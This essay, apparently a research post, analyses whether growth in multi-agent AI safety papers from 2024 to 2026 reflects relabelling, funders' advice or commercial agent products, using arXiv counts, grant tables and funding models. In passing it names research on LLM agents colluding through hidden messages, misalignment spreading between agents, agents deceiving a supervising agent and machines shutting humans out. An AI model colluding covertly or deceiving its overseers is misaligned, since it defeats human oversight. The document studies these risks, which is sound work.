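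The five safety-motivated papers are *LegalSim*; the position paper by Hu and colleagues; *Audit the Whisper*, on detecting LLM agents that collude through hidden messages; *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, on stereotypes that emerge and grow stronger in groups of agents; and *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*. Under a stricter definition, *LegalSim* and the access-control paper could be excluded, because both problems can arise with one agent. A broader definition could add five papers: *R3R*, the robustness study, a paper on reaching agreement despite unreliable members, one on self-driving cars that choose routes selfishly, and one on how LLM agents form norms of cooperation.

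None of the five papers in the main count is an ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) study with a new introduction. Four of the ten papers in the generous count come from MARL and control, and all four would have looked ordinary before 2024. A loose search finds papers like these in any year, so they add little to the growth.

The older field also mostly keeps its own name. Seven of the 50 titles mention multi-agent reinforcement learning, and none of those seven contains "safe" or "safety". The only one of the 50 titles that contains either word is that of *R3R*, a paper on collision avoidance. A keyword search for those two words would therefore find *R3R* and miss all five safety-motivated papers.

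An early copy of *Authors and titles for March 2026* (2026) shows the same pattern. Only one of its 26 titles contains the word "safe", and that paper is about using multi-agent reinforcement learning to split a neural network's work between devices while protecting privacy. The word isn't in the title of *Thought Virus*, which is about misalignment that spreads from agent to agent.

Fifty titles are a small sample, and these come from roughly the first three weeks of one month. All have cs.MA as their main category, and relabelled work could be more common among papers whose main category is machine learning or security. A fuller check would draw papers at random from all the categories and have two people apply the test independently.

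### Borrowing from security and from older agent research

The five safety-motivated papers drew on older fields, but MARL wasn't the main one. Access control (deciding who may read a file or run a command) and hidden messages have been security topics for decades. The paper on stereotypes extends a large literature on bias in single language models to groups of them. These look like old methods and concerns applied to a new system, and whether they count as relabelling depends on the details. Giving each LLM agent a password would change access control very little, but the problem changes a good deal when one agent can pass on, in its own words, information that another agent was never allowed to see.

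Relabelled work is more likely to come from LLM-agent engineering than from MARL, because there is so much of it and its subject is so close to multi-agent safety. An engineer can describe the everyday failures of agent teams as either a reliability problem or a safety problem without changing the experiment. But none of the 17 engineering titles in the sample makes a claim about safety, so the October list shows only that relabelling is possible.

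The term "multi-agent" can also be borrowed. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a position paper of May 2025, that LLM researchers have taken over the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without its ideas. The sceptic alleges the reverse, that old research has been given a new name.

They support the complaint with surveys of the literature. In older work, agents usually act independently and at their own pace, so designers have to plan for an agent receiving new data before it has finished with the last batch. Researchers worked out standard solutions to such problems in the 1990s. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works on LLM agents that dealt explicitly with this kind of timing, though one reading list for the field has more than 1,400 entries. Of more than 60 papers that mention "emergent" behaviour, only a few had a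 clear way to measure it. Several systems that their makers call multi-agent just ask many models the same question and take a majority vote.

Some of the growth in multi-agent safety papers may be mislabelled single-agent work. If a system described as a group of agents only takes a vote among separate answers, a study of its mistakes isn't about interaction, so it falls outside multi-agent safety however serious the mistakes are.

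The complaint has limits. La Malfa and colleagues made it in the NeurIPS track for position papers, and they chose most of their examples to support their position. They acknowledge the reply that a central coordinator is enough for most practical tasks, in which case old theory about independent agents may not be needed. Several of them also come from the older field and would benefit if newcomers cited it more, including Michael Wooldridge, who has worked on multi-agent systems for more than 30 years. Wooldridge was warmer a year later in his keynote at the field's main conference, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs* (2026). He credited language models with giving "new life to our old dream" of a team of artificial experts, and he pointed to Google DeepMind's co-scientist as a system with exactly the structure that researchers had imagined decades ago.

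### What grantees did before their grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation's grants allow a different check. If its money mainly led people to rename existing projects, most recipients should have come from MARL or game theory and gone on doing much the same work. The table covers the twelve grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in December 2024 and five more that the Cooperative AI Foundation described in July 2025. It classes each by whether MARL or game theory was already a main line of work for at least one recipient. (Four other grants from 2025 had no public description by then.)

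| Earlier work on MARL or game theory | First list | Later list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Arguably | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| No | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The clear cases on the first list are Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster, Joseph Halpern, Wolfram Barfuss, Ariel Procaccia, and the teams that include David Parkes, Natasha Jaques and Michael Wellman. The arguable cases are Dylan Hadfield-Menell, better known for aligning AI with people's wishes; Akbir Khan, who was still a doctoral student; and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who came from cognitive science. The remaining grant went to a psychologist and a roboticist. On the later list, only Eugene Vinitsky clearly came from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

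At least two-thirds of the first twelve grants went to people already in the older fields, and most of the later five did not. Either the Foundation began with researchers who could start at once and then looked outside those fields, or outsiders began to apply. Five grants are too few to tell which. A recipient's background shows only who did the work, so the projects are better evidence of whether the research is new.

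Khan's grant, worth £10,000, comes closest to ordinary MARL. It concerned opponent shaping, in which one learning agent takes account of how its own actions will change what another agent learns. Suppose two agents repeatedly play a game that pays each of them 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. An agent that cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Cheating pays more in any single round, so ordinary learners tend to end up with 1 point each. Write V₁ for the first agent's expected score, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two policies. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise

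V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

as though the other's policy were fixed. A shaping agent changes θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent will make when it next learns, which itself depends on θ₁. The shaping agent may find that rewarding cooperation now makes the other more cooperative later, and both can then earn 3 points.

Khan tested existing methods on new learners and extended them to more complex games. Multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers had been developing opponent shaping, in which one agent steers another's learning, for years and would probably have scaled it up without a safety charity's funding. The harm, a bad result for both agents, is also a low score in the game, so the test doesn't clearly separate safety research from older multi-agent learning. An agent that can shape another's learning could also use that ability to exploit it.

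Wellman and Mithun Chakraborty received $347,424 to measure how cooperative AI agents are when their interests partly conflict. They planned to cover both LLM and MARL agents and to judge them by the results they achieve for others, not just by good intentions. They are applying an older field's way of thinking to a new system, with a measure that bears directly on the harm. Wellman also still works in the older field. The March 2026 listing includes a paper by Austin Nguyen and Wellman on finding equilibria in MARL from recorded data, and its title doesn't mention safety.

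Sophia Hatz's project has no roots in multi-agent reinforcement learning, although a political scientist might recognise its questions. Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop measures of AI systems' ability to coerce. Some of the skills involved, such as making a threat or promise believable, are also useful for cooperation, so simply banning them could do damage.

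### Whether MARL is safety work at all

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) papers funded under a safety heading might reduce the risks from interacting agents even if researchers would have written exactly the same papers anyway. Some people would call them safety research for that reason. Others doubt that MARL reduces these risks, even when researchers intend it to.

In 2020, Andrew Critch, a researcher on extinction-level risks from AI, gave the best-known sceptical assessment of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) as safety research. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten fields on how much new work in them would help prevent AI disasters comparable to human extinction. MARL got 2 out of 10, compared with 8 for research on interpreting models and 7 for computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences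 into one decision. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

MARL got its low score because Critch thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might themselves endanger people. Critch still expected most of the extinction risk over the coming decades and centuries to come from the complexity of systems with many agents, and gave MARL 6 out of 10 for teaching how hard such systems are to control. The most promising work, in Critch's view, was on cooperation between agents that had trained separately and had competing goals, because it could prevent destructive conflicts. But machines that cooperate well with one another might also gradually shut humans out.

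The strength of this argument depends on whether companies wait for the research. If they hold back groups of agents until the agents can cooperate, better methods bring the danger sooner, but if they deploy the agents anyway, better methods reduce accidents. Companies began selling the LLM agents of 2025 while researchers were still documenting how often groups of them failed, which suggests that companies don't wait long. Critch's worry about collusion applies whether or not they wait.

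The score also depends on how research is classified. A researcher who designs a voting rule to help learning agents share a fishing lake could file the work under MARL, which scores 2 out of 10, or computational social choice, which scores 7. The scores concern human extinction, which is far more severe than the harms most multi-agent safety papers address. Research that stops pricing agents from overcharging drivers may be worth doing even if it does nothing for human survival.

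Critch also gave MARL a neglect score of 4 for 2020, on a scale where 10 means badly neglected, and expected the score to fall to 0 by 2030, partly because agents that train against one another provide useful lessons for learning algorithms. But Critch doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded" unless arguments like those in the post changed people's thinking. On this view, MARL would grow without any help from funders, but they could change which questions it addressed.

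The best reply to the charge of relabelling is that new fields rarely start with new people. Someone has to persuade researchers who already have the skills to work on a different problem, and their early papers will naturally use familiar methods. Christian Schroeder de Witt, for example, joined Foerster's group on the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2021 grant, whose stated subject was machine learning among several agents. By 2025 he had published the research agenda on multi-agent security. His research question had clearly changed, though he may well have turned to security without the grant.

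The complaint by La Malfa and colleagues also supports this reply. If newcomers are spending time on timing and communication problems that others solved in the 1990s, an experienced researcher who joins them can spare them that work. But people tend to pick problems that suit their tools, and MARL's tools work best in small games where every outcome has a score. A group that has spent ten years on such games may study collusion between two simulated sellers rather than the messier case in which LLM agents reach an understanding through hints in ordinary emails.

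The backgrounds of the Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellows suggest that the field now draws on people from outside multi-agent learning. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 people chosen from 240 applicants. (The Foundation says applications have risen 35% since the first round, but its earlier figure of 150 applicants for that round would make the rise 60%.) Three fellows clearly have a background in multi-agent learning or game theory, and two more have studied neighbouring subjects such as social choice. The others come from areas including statistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Aashiq Muhamed, who spent four years building AI systems at Amazon before starting a doctorate, plans to examine models' internal workings to find out what drives agents to collude. The fellows wrote their plans to win a fellowship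 on this subject, so their later papers will be better evidence of what they chose to study.

Relabelling can make a count more accurate. If Google DeepMind republished its older tests of cooperation under a safety heading, the count would rise without any new research, but it would be closer to the amount of relevant work than the zero that Delaney and colleagues found.

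## Whether the dates and the sums of money fit

Relabelled papers were rare in the October 2025 sample, so most of the growth needs another explanation. Dates can rule out some possible causes, because a report cannot influence papers that came out before anyone had read it. Sums of money can also limit how much of the growth a funder could have caused, because one that awards less than $1 million a year can have paid for only a limited number of papers.

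### Advice, products and papers on one timeline

The dates of the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcements come from its own news list. The last column gives the number of entries each month in arXiv's cs.MA category.

| Period | Advice and funding | Products | Entries in cs.MA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | Research agenda for cooperative AI (2020); the Foundation's first grants (2021) | – | 90 in March 2020, 92 in October 2020, 78 in December 2022 |
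| 2023 | First grant for work on LLMs; talk on multi-agent risks at NeurIPS | AutoGPT; free kits for building agents | 102 in December |
| January to August 2024 | The Foundation's 2024 strategy (July) | – | 127 in March |
| September to December 2024 | IAPS analysis of company research (September) | Computer Use; MCP | 113 in September, 104 in December |
| January to March 2025 | First doctoral fellows (10 January); risk report (19 February) | Operator | 140 in January, 188 in March |
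| April to August 2025 | IAPS expert survey (May) | A2A | 181 in June, 201 in July |
| September to December 2025 | – | Payment protocols for agents | 274 in October, 243 in November |
| January to June 2026 | Joint $10 million call (11 June) | Moltbook | About 480 a month, from a five-day count on 3 June |
| July to December 2026 | Applications close (8 August); decisions due in autumn | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation | – |

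Some of the growth came before September 2024, so advice from that month or later cannot explain it. The category had 127 entries in March 2024, up from 90 in March 2020, and a review of agents that write software found nearly four times as many studies from 2024 as from 2023. The 2020 agenda or the early grants could have contributed to that early growth. But nearly all of the rise in the category came in 2025, late enough for the newer advice to have contributed.

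Guidance does not easily explain the increase in March 2025, which had 61 more entries than March 2024. Anyone who read the risk report on 19 February had less than six weeks to write and post a paper in response by the end of March. Researchers did post papers about Moltbook within weeks of its opening, but such quick responses are unlikely to account for many of the 61. The IAPS analysis had been out for six months by then, but it was written for funders. Most of the extra papers also had nothing to do with safety. If one in ten did, as in the October 2025 sample, the month had about six more safety papers than a year earlier, a difference small enough for almost any cause to explain.

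Timing is also a problem for the products of late 2024. Anthropic released MCP only five weeks before January 2025, when the category already had 140 entries. The models and free kits of 2023 fit the dates better if researchers needed a year or more to learn the tools and finish their studies.

If fashion caused the growth, the growth should compound, because each year's papers and workshops attract the next year's authors. Entries did roughly double in the year to late 2025 and may have more than doubled in the year to June 2026. But steadily better and cheaper agents would produce the same curve, so the counts are consistent with either cause.

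If researchers had only relabelled their papers by rewriting the introductions, the category would have stayed the same size while the share of papers about safety rose. The category doubled, so relabelling cannot explain its growth, though it could explain part of any rise in the safety share.

### How long a grant takes to produce a paper

Nobody appears to have measured the delay between funding and first publication for multi-agent safety, so the best figures come from large public funders. Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, examined 27,016 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 2008 and 2014. On average, the first paper came out 15.2 months after the project began. The average was 22.4 months for behavioural and social research, and 12.4 months for biomedical projects with neither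 human nor animal subjects, which are probably the closest match to computer science in these data.

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked older American grants and found that the number of papers per grant usually peaked two to four years after the grant began. But about 35% of the grants that the National Science Foundation started in 2011 produced at least half of their papers within a year.

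The delay before a paper reaches arXiv is probably shorter, because computer scientists tend to post their work months before a journal or conference publishes it. In one example from the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, Wolfram Barfuss's project on how agents learn to cooperate began in 2023 and had a paper forthcoming in the journal PNAS by December 2024.

If its first paper took as long as is typical for an NIH grant, a grant whose first paper appeared in early 2025 would have begun around the end of 2023. Five of the Foundation's grants began in 2023, including the $450,000 for research on cooperation among LLMs, so the dates of its early funding fit. The money it awarded in 2024 came too late to explain much of the rise in early 2025. Papers from the 2024 grants would peak between 2026 and 2028 if they followed the American pattern.

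The joint call of June 2026 came later still. If its winners begin in January 2027, their first papers should appear in early 2028, or perhaps as preprints in late 2027. The estimate of 480 entries a month comes from a five-day count of 115, made eight days before the call was announced, so even news of the call cannot have affected it.

Riley and colleagues found another reason to distrust acknowledgements as evidence of a funder's influence. They had to discard nearly 16,000 papers, about 3.5% of the total, that came out before their linked grants began. Grantees can link a grant to any paper, however loose the connection.

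### A ceiling on directly funded papers

Tilli put the Foundation's new grants in 2024 at £657,000, or about $840,000 at that year's exchange rate. Let M be the amount a funder awards each year, G the size of its average grant, and k the number of papers a grant produces over its whole life. Then:

funded papers per year = (M / G) × k

This assumes that the funder awards the same amount every year, so that papers from older grants make up for those the newest grants have yet to produce. The assumption overstates how many papers the Foundation's grants would produce in 2025, because none of the grants on its list began in 2022.

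The other starting values are:

- An average grant of $260,000, which is the average for the twelve grants that the Foundation had listed by December 2024.
- Five papers per grant. This is a guess, and the evidence for other values is below.
- 250 papers a year on multi-agent safety. The eight months of 2025 with usable totals average 206 entries in cs.MA, or about 2,500 a year, and one in ten papers in the October sample was about safety.
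- Every funded paper is about multi-agent safety, and none would exist without the grant.

With these values the Foundation pays for 3.2 grants a year and 16 papers, about 6% of the total. The last assumption makes the result an upper limit, because some of the Foundation's grants are for other subjects and some grantees would have written the same papers with other money.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

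| Change | Funded papers a year | Share of relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6% |
| Average grant of $150,000 | 28 | 11% |
| Average grant of $500,000 | 8 | 3% |
| 1 paper per grant | 3 | 1% |
| 17 papers per grant | 55 | 22% |
| 100 relevant papers a year | 16 | 16% |
| 500 relevant papers a year | 16 | 3% |
| $1.88 million a year | 36 | 14% |
| $3 million a year | 58 | 23% |
| 16 doctoral fellows added, with two papers each a year | 48 | 19% |

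The $1.88 million is the total for the seven grants with a 2024 start date on the Foundation's first list and on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of July 2025. It is more than twice what Tilli reported for 2024, presumably because the Foundation had approved some of those grants the year before. The $3 million row shows what the Foundation would have spent each year if it had put its whole $15 million commitment into research grants, spread evenly over five years. The grants it had listed by the end of 2024 came to far less.

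The estimate of relevant papers ranges from 100 to 500, depending on how strictly a reader sorts titles. The low figure assumes that 4% of papers are relevant, the share from a strict sorting of December 2025 titles. The high figure assumes 20%, the share from a generous sorting of October titles. Both figures leave out safety papers without the cs.MA tag, so the true number is probably higher and the funded share lower.

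The number of papers per grant is the hardest value to estimate. Riley and colleagues found an average of 17 papers linked to each NIH grant, but those grants are much larger than the Foundation's. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) puts a standard NIH grant at roughly $1.7 million, and dividing that by 17 gives a cost of about $100,000 a paper. This figure is rough because the two studies cover different years. At that cost, $840,000 would fund about eight papers, half the starting estimate.

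A grant leads to fewer additional papers than are credited to it. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* uses successful and unsuccessful NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 and finds that winning a grant led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. Many unsuccessful applicants presumably found other funding or published anyway. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), a study of Swiss research grants, finds a larger effect of about one additional article in each of the three years after the award. At the Swiss rate, the Foundation's grants would add about ten papers a year, or 4% of the total. They would add about three at the American rate.

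Using the high values for grant size, papers per grant and relevant papers gives 95 funded papers out of 100. Each $150,000 grant would then have to produce 17 papers, at less than $9,000 each. Using the low values gives fewer than two funded papers out of 500.

Other funders also gave money, so grants could have paid for more papers than the Foundation's awards alone, but there is no complete list of what those funders spent. At the starting price of $52,000 a paper, paying for all 250 would take $13 million a year, more than 15 times what the Foundation awarded in 2024. Scaling Trust, the British government programme with nearly £50 million, could pay for that many, but as of October 2026 it had listed only a first group of teams.

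Direct grants therefore explain little of the growth up to the end of 2025. The guidance explanation could still be right, because it also covers people who changed their work after reading a report or entering a contest without receiving any money. If one in ten entries in cs.MA was about safety in both years, the number of safety papers rose from about 140 in 2024 to 250 in 2025. To account for half of that rise, guidance would have had to prompt 55 papers, 39 more than the Foundation's grants could have paid for. The Foundation's two contests drew 117 teams and 197 participants. If one in eight of them wrote a safety paper in 2025 that they would not otherwise have written, that would account for those 39 papers.

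Nobody seems to have checked how many researchers changed direction because of the funders' advice. Someone who thinks this advice caused the growth could attribute any number of papers to persuasion, however small the grants were, so the explanation needs independent evidence of how readily researchers change direction.

### What it takes to move a researcher

The best-known study of this question, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), covers biomedical scientists. The NIH sometimes invites applications on a topic it has chosen, and Myers used these invitations to see which scientists would leave their usual subjects for the money. Myers found that it takes substantial funding to get a scientist to change subject even slightly.

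Whether scientists applied depended far more on how close the topic was to their earlier work than on the money on offer. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists whose work was already fairly close to the topic were still much less likely to apply than those who were practically working on it.

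Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper. In it, Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract omits this figure, so it may have changed. Myers's view of whether such funding is worthwhile shifted a little. The earlier abstract describes the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as similar, while the published one suggests that directed funding may more than repay its extra cost, because more productive scientists pursue it.

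An extra $1 million a year for one scientist is more than the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded to everyone in 2024. Biomedical laboratories are expensive, so the dollar figure may not apply to computer science, though the four-fold increase might apply better. A $260,000 grant spread over two years pays $130,000 a year. Four times that is $520,000, so the Foundation's 2024 budget would have paid for one or two such moves.

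Myers's result fits the Foundation's early choices, since at least two-thirds of its first twelve grants went to people who already worked on multi-agent learning or game theory. They were the cheapest people to recruit, but they were also the most likely to have written similar papers anyway, which weakens the guidance explanation.

If large sums of money only slightly change what scientists study, a free report should change it even less. This is a serious objection to the idea that guidance worked mainly by persuasion, but it applies most strongly to established scientists with staff, equipment and a reputation in one subject. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has little to give up. The Foundation's summer schools and fellowships are for people near that stage, so if persuasion worked on anyone, it probably worked on them.

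Computer scientists may also change subject more easily when a new tool does part of the work. Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing device for its Xbox games console, in November 2010, and hackers soon released software that let people use it with other machines. Until then, researchers had to write their own complex programs to track movement in three dimensions. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, treated the unexpected launch as a natural experiment, comparing researchers in motion sensing with similar researchers elsewhere in computer science and electrical engineering before and after it.

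Researchers who already worked on motion sensing published 9% more than their matched controls and covered a wider range of topics. For people who came to the subject from outside, the increase was 65%. Part of that larger figure may reflect who they were, since they seem to have qualified for the group by taking up motion sensing after the launch, and people who start something new may be unusually productive at the time. The figures for newcomers avoid this problem. Among authors appearing in the publication database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose as follows:

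| Year | Share of new authors with a motion-sensing paper |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.99% |
| 2011 | 1.31% |
| 2012 | 1.81% |
| 2013 | 2.41% |
| 2014 | 2.50% |

The share took about three years to more than double. Free kits for building LLM agents appeared in 2022 and 2023, and cs.MA doubled in 2025, so a delay of about two years between the tools and the papers looks ordinary. The comparison supports the commercial explanation for research on agents as a whole. The support is weaker for safety research, because Kinect made movement easier to study, and Furman and Teodoridis did not ask whether anyone studied the harm Kinect might do.

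Researchers also move when their old subject becomes harder to fund. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) follows American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. As relations between the two countries worsened, these scientists had trouble winning grants and tended to change topics. Those who moved further from their earlier work lost less funding but tended to receive fewer citations. Something milder could have happened in multi-agent reinforcement learning. If reviewers and students lost interest in small simulated games once LLMs could negotiate in plain English, some researchers would have moved to LLM agents because their old subject had become harder to pursue. They could have done so without a funding call or a product aimed at them, and an interviewer who asked what had attracted them to the new subject could easily miss this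 reason.

### Agents as a cause of the advice

The two explanations overlap, because the funders give commercial agents as part of the reason for their advice. Google DeepMind opened its case for the June 2026 call by predicting that millions of agents built by different organisations would soon interact, and warned that "the complexity of multi-agent interactions is outpacing existing safety models". The call would have been hard to justify if no agents had been on sale or about to be.

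Deployment can therefore produce papers by two routes. Some researchers see the agents and study them, while others respond to a funder who has seen the agents. Some invented numbers show what this does to the credit:

| Situation | Safety papers a year |
|---|---|
| No agents on sale and no advice | 100 |
| Agents on sale but no advice | 160 |
| Agents on sale and advice from funders | 200 |

Suppose the number of papers rose by 100, and funders would have given no advice if there had been no commercial agents. Without the advice there would have been 40 fewer papers, and without the agents 100 fewer, because there would have been no advice either. Adding the two effects gives 140, which counts the 40 papers twice. Crediting the agents only with the papers that advice cannot explain gives 60, which leaves out the 40 that the agents led to through the funders' advice.

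Advice can also matter a great deal without being the original cause. In this example, the agents prompted the funder to act, but those 40 papers would not exist if it hadn't.

Some of the advice came before commercial LLM agents, so their sale cannot have caused the 2020 agenda for cooperative AI or the 2021 grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the joint call traces its ideas to 13 earlier works, starting with Marvin Minsky in 1986, and eight of them date from 2020 or before. The expectation that agents would arrive may have motivated some of these works, but in that case the cause was a forecast rather than the products themselves.

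The amount of funding followed the spread of commercial agents more closely than the ideas did. By December 2024, after more than three years of grantmaking, the Foundation had listed about $3.1 million in grants. Eighteen months later, when agents were in wide use and research on them was already growing fast, the partners offered up to $10 million in one call. At least up to the middle of 2026, the large sums look more like a response to the growth in research than a cause of it.

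Google DeepMind's part in the call fits both the commercial explanation, because its parent company has agent products, and the funders' advice explanation, because members of its staff have roles at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Attributing the whole $10 million to either cause would overstate that cause.

A product that arrived without warning, as Kinect did, would provide a cleaner test, because funders would have no time to react before researchers did. Moltbook comes closest, and the speed of the papers about it suggests that researchers respond directly to agents. But earlier advice may have influenced even those papers, because a researcher who had already read about collusion and conflict among agents would have known what to look for when a public site full of agents appeared.

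## Whether advice changed which problems were studied

The mix of problems studied is a better test of whether advice had an influence than the total number of papers, because almost everything raises the total. Cheaper models, new workshops and papers that each report less all increase the number of papers on every problem. Let M be the number of safety papers about agents of different principals, and S the number about teams with a single principal. If cheaper models double both, the share M / (M + S) stays the same. If researchers follow advice to move from one kind of problem to the other, the share changes even when the total doesn't.

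Commercial products are likely to draw researchers toward reliability, security and the systems companies already run, in which a team of agents acts for one person or organization. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners instead asked for work on agents that act for different people or organizations. They expected markets to cover only part of that work.

The test works best between February 2025, when the Foundation's risk report came out, and January 2026, when Moltbook gave researchers a public product full of agents with different owners. A rise in the multi-principal share during 2025 would favour advice more clearly than a rise in 2026, which would fit either explanation. But grants usually take over a year to produce a first paper, so any effect of advice in 2025 would have to come from persuasion or from money funders had awarded by early 2024.

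### Telling one principal from several

*MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, defines a session as multi-principal if at least two independent principals have an agent each and none of them has authority over the others' agents. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent both want the same meeting room, neither Alice nor Bob can settle the matter for both, whereas someone at a company can settle a conflict within its own team of agents. Agents of different principals also can't be relied on to follow the same safety policy or report honestly, and the records of what happened are split between organisations. Many papers can therefore be sorted by whether anyone would have the authority to decide if the agents disagreed.

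The question also helps with security papers. An attacker who hijacks one agent in a bank's team has different goals from the bank, but the bank can still shut that agent down, so the system has a single principal and an intruder. If the attacker instead sends its own agent to trade with the bank's agent, the bank can't shut the attacker's agent down.

Searching for the word "principal" works badly. Of four papers from 2026 that a search on the subject returned, only *MPAC* is squarely about agents of different principals:

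- Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, call a supervising agent the principal and ask how the agents under it might deceive it. One company could own them all.
- *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) has several principals but only one agent.
- *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) concerns an agent that deals with other people on its principal's behalf, like the voice agents in the Qwen app and on Honor's phones that call restaurants to book a table. The party on the other end is often a person.

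### What recent papers study

The October 2025 sample of 50 titles from arXiv's cs.MA category gives a rough idea of the mix of problems studied. At least 15 of its 17 titles on LLM-agent engineering suggest one team of agents working on one job, such as trading or managing Alzheimer's disease. The possible exceptions are a plan for disaster management, which might involve several agencies, and a system for "multi-stakeholder" agents.

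The ten papers in the generous count of safety work are more varied. Three involve agents with opposing interests: litigants in the simulated lawsuits of *LegalSim*, self-driving cars that choose routes selfishly, and LLM agents that form norms of cooperation. *Audit the Whisper*, on hidden collusion, could be a fourth, because colluding agents often belong to different sellers. The remaining six concern problems that can arise inside one company's team of agents, such as stereotypes or unreliable members.

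On this count, 30% to 40% of the safety papers deal with opposing interests, compared with at most 12% of the engineering papers. Funders wanted safety research to focus on this topic, but the difference doesn't show that they caused it. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning were already studying selfish agents and shared resources in 2017. The earlier share of safety-related papers about opposing interests is unknown, and if it was half in 2019, for example, 30% to 40% would be a fall.

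Security research looks more like the work that commercial products would prompt. *SoK* (September 2026) surveys the security of multi-agent LLM systems. Its title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security. Of 13 titles in its reference list, ten concern attacks on a group of agents, faulty members or security in general. Three suggest agents with different owners or interests: one on security across organisational domains, one on agents that refuse to cooperate, and a security benchmark for agent-to-agent protocols. The benchmark complicates the comparison because it tests companies' own standards. The 13 titles are also only a small part of the list, and any security survey will favour attacks.

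*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes work on LLM agents whose interests partly conflict as having only begun. One of its examples is a framework in which agents contribute in turn to a shared pot, and the right rewards make contributing the best choice at every step. In a simpler, invented version, four agents have one point each. Any point an agent puts in the pot doubles, and all four share the result equally, so a contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 0.5. Each agent does better by keeping its point, although all would have 2 if everyone contributed. A bonus of 0.6 for each contribution raises the return to 1.1, which makes contributing the better choice.

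A company can set, pay and enforce that bonus within its own team, but in a multi-principal system there may be nobody with the authority to do so. A paper can therefore study conflicting interests and still leave out what makes multi-principal problems hard, by assuming that someone has this authority.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) raises a related doubt about the experiments. Much of the research on mixed motives uses negotiation games. In one game, six agents bargain over five issues. Each agent has private preferences and a minimum deal it will accept, and it may be cooperative, greedy or a saboteur. Agents' behaviour depends so heavily on context that the results may not carry over to a real purchasing department. The funders' interest in realistic testbeds therefore makes sense, and counting papers would not reveal this problem.

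In June 2026, sixteen months after the risk report, *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* still described the frameworks, training methods and benchmarks for agents as overwhelmingly built around one user. Some benchmarks reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent tells a car dealer the most its principal would pay, a test of helpfulness can count that as a success because the agent helped the person it was talking to. The other evidence also suggests that the subject was neglected, although people who write a new paper have a reason to say so.

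In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, part of the 2026 call, the funders ask for ways to test how attacks spread between agents and how one failure sets off others. Any company with a large team of agents would want both, so papers on these subjects can't show whether advice or commercial demand led to the research. The funders also ask for a workable formal definition of when a group of agents counts as one "collective agent" with goals of its own. Customers seem unlikely to pay for that, so growth in research on it would be better evidence that advice mattered.

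### Areas with and without advice

Multi-agent safety can also be compared with areas that had only the advice or only the products. "Safety by design" had only the advice. It means building AI systems on principles that give strong reasons, ideally proofs, to expect them to be safe, rather than relying on tests that find no dangerous behaviour. Delaney and colleagues found only two papers on it from the three companies they studied, and listed it as neglected, along with multi-agent safety. They thought it unlikely to make current or near-future products more useful, and no comparable wave of products followed.

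Code generation by LLM agents had the products. Companies sold coding agents widely, and safety funders had no evident part in the research.

The best available counts for the safety areas come from two editions of an annual review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The numbers for code generation are counts of peer-reviewed studies from *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation*. The remaining cell is for sparse coding, the technique for reading a model's internal workings.

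| | No surge of related products | Surge of related products |
|---|---|---|
| Named as neglected in 2024 | Safety by design: 3 outputs in 2024, 7 in 2025 | Multi-agent safety: 10 outputs in 2024, 24 in 2025 |
| Not named as neglected | Sparse coding: 17 outputs in 2024, 44 in 2025 | Code generation: 42 studies in 2024, 21 in the first half of 2025 |

Two of the cells required judgement. The figure for safety by design covers "guaranteed safe AI", the attempt to prove that a system stays within a stated level of risk, and "Scientist AI", a plan for models that predict without acting. The 2024 edition treated them as one subject and the 2025 edition split them. For multi-agent safety, the 2024 edition listed six outputs, some only loosely about interacting agents, under two programmes on cooperation. It also listed at least four relevant papers under attacks on models, including one on secret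 collusion and one on malicious instructions that pass from one LLM to another. Leaving those four out would make the growth look fourfold instead of 2.4-fold.

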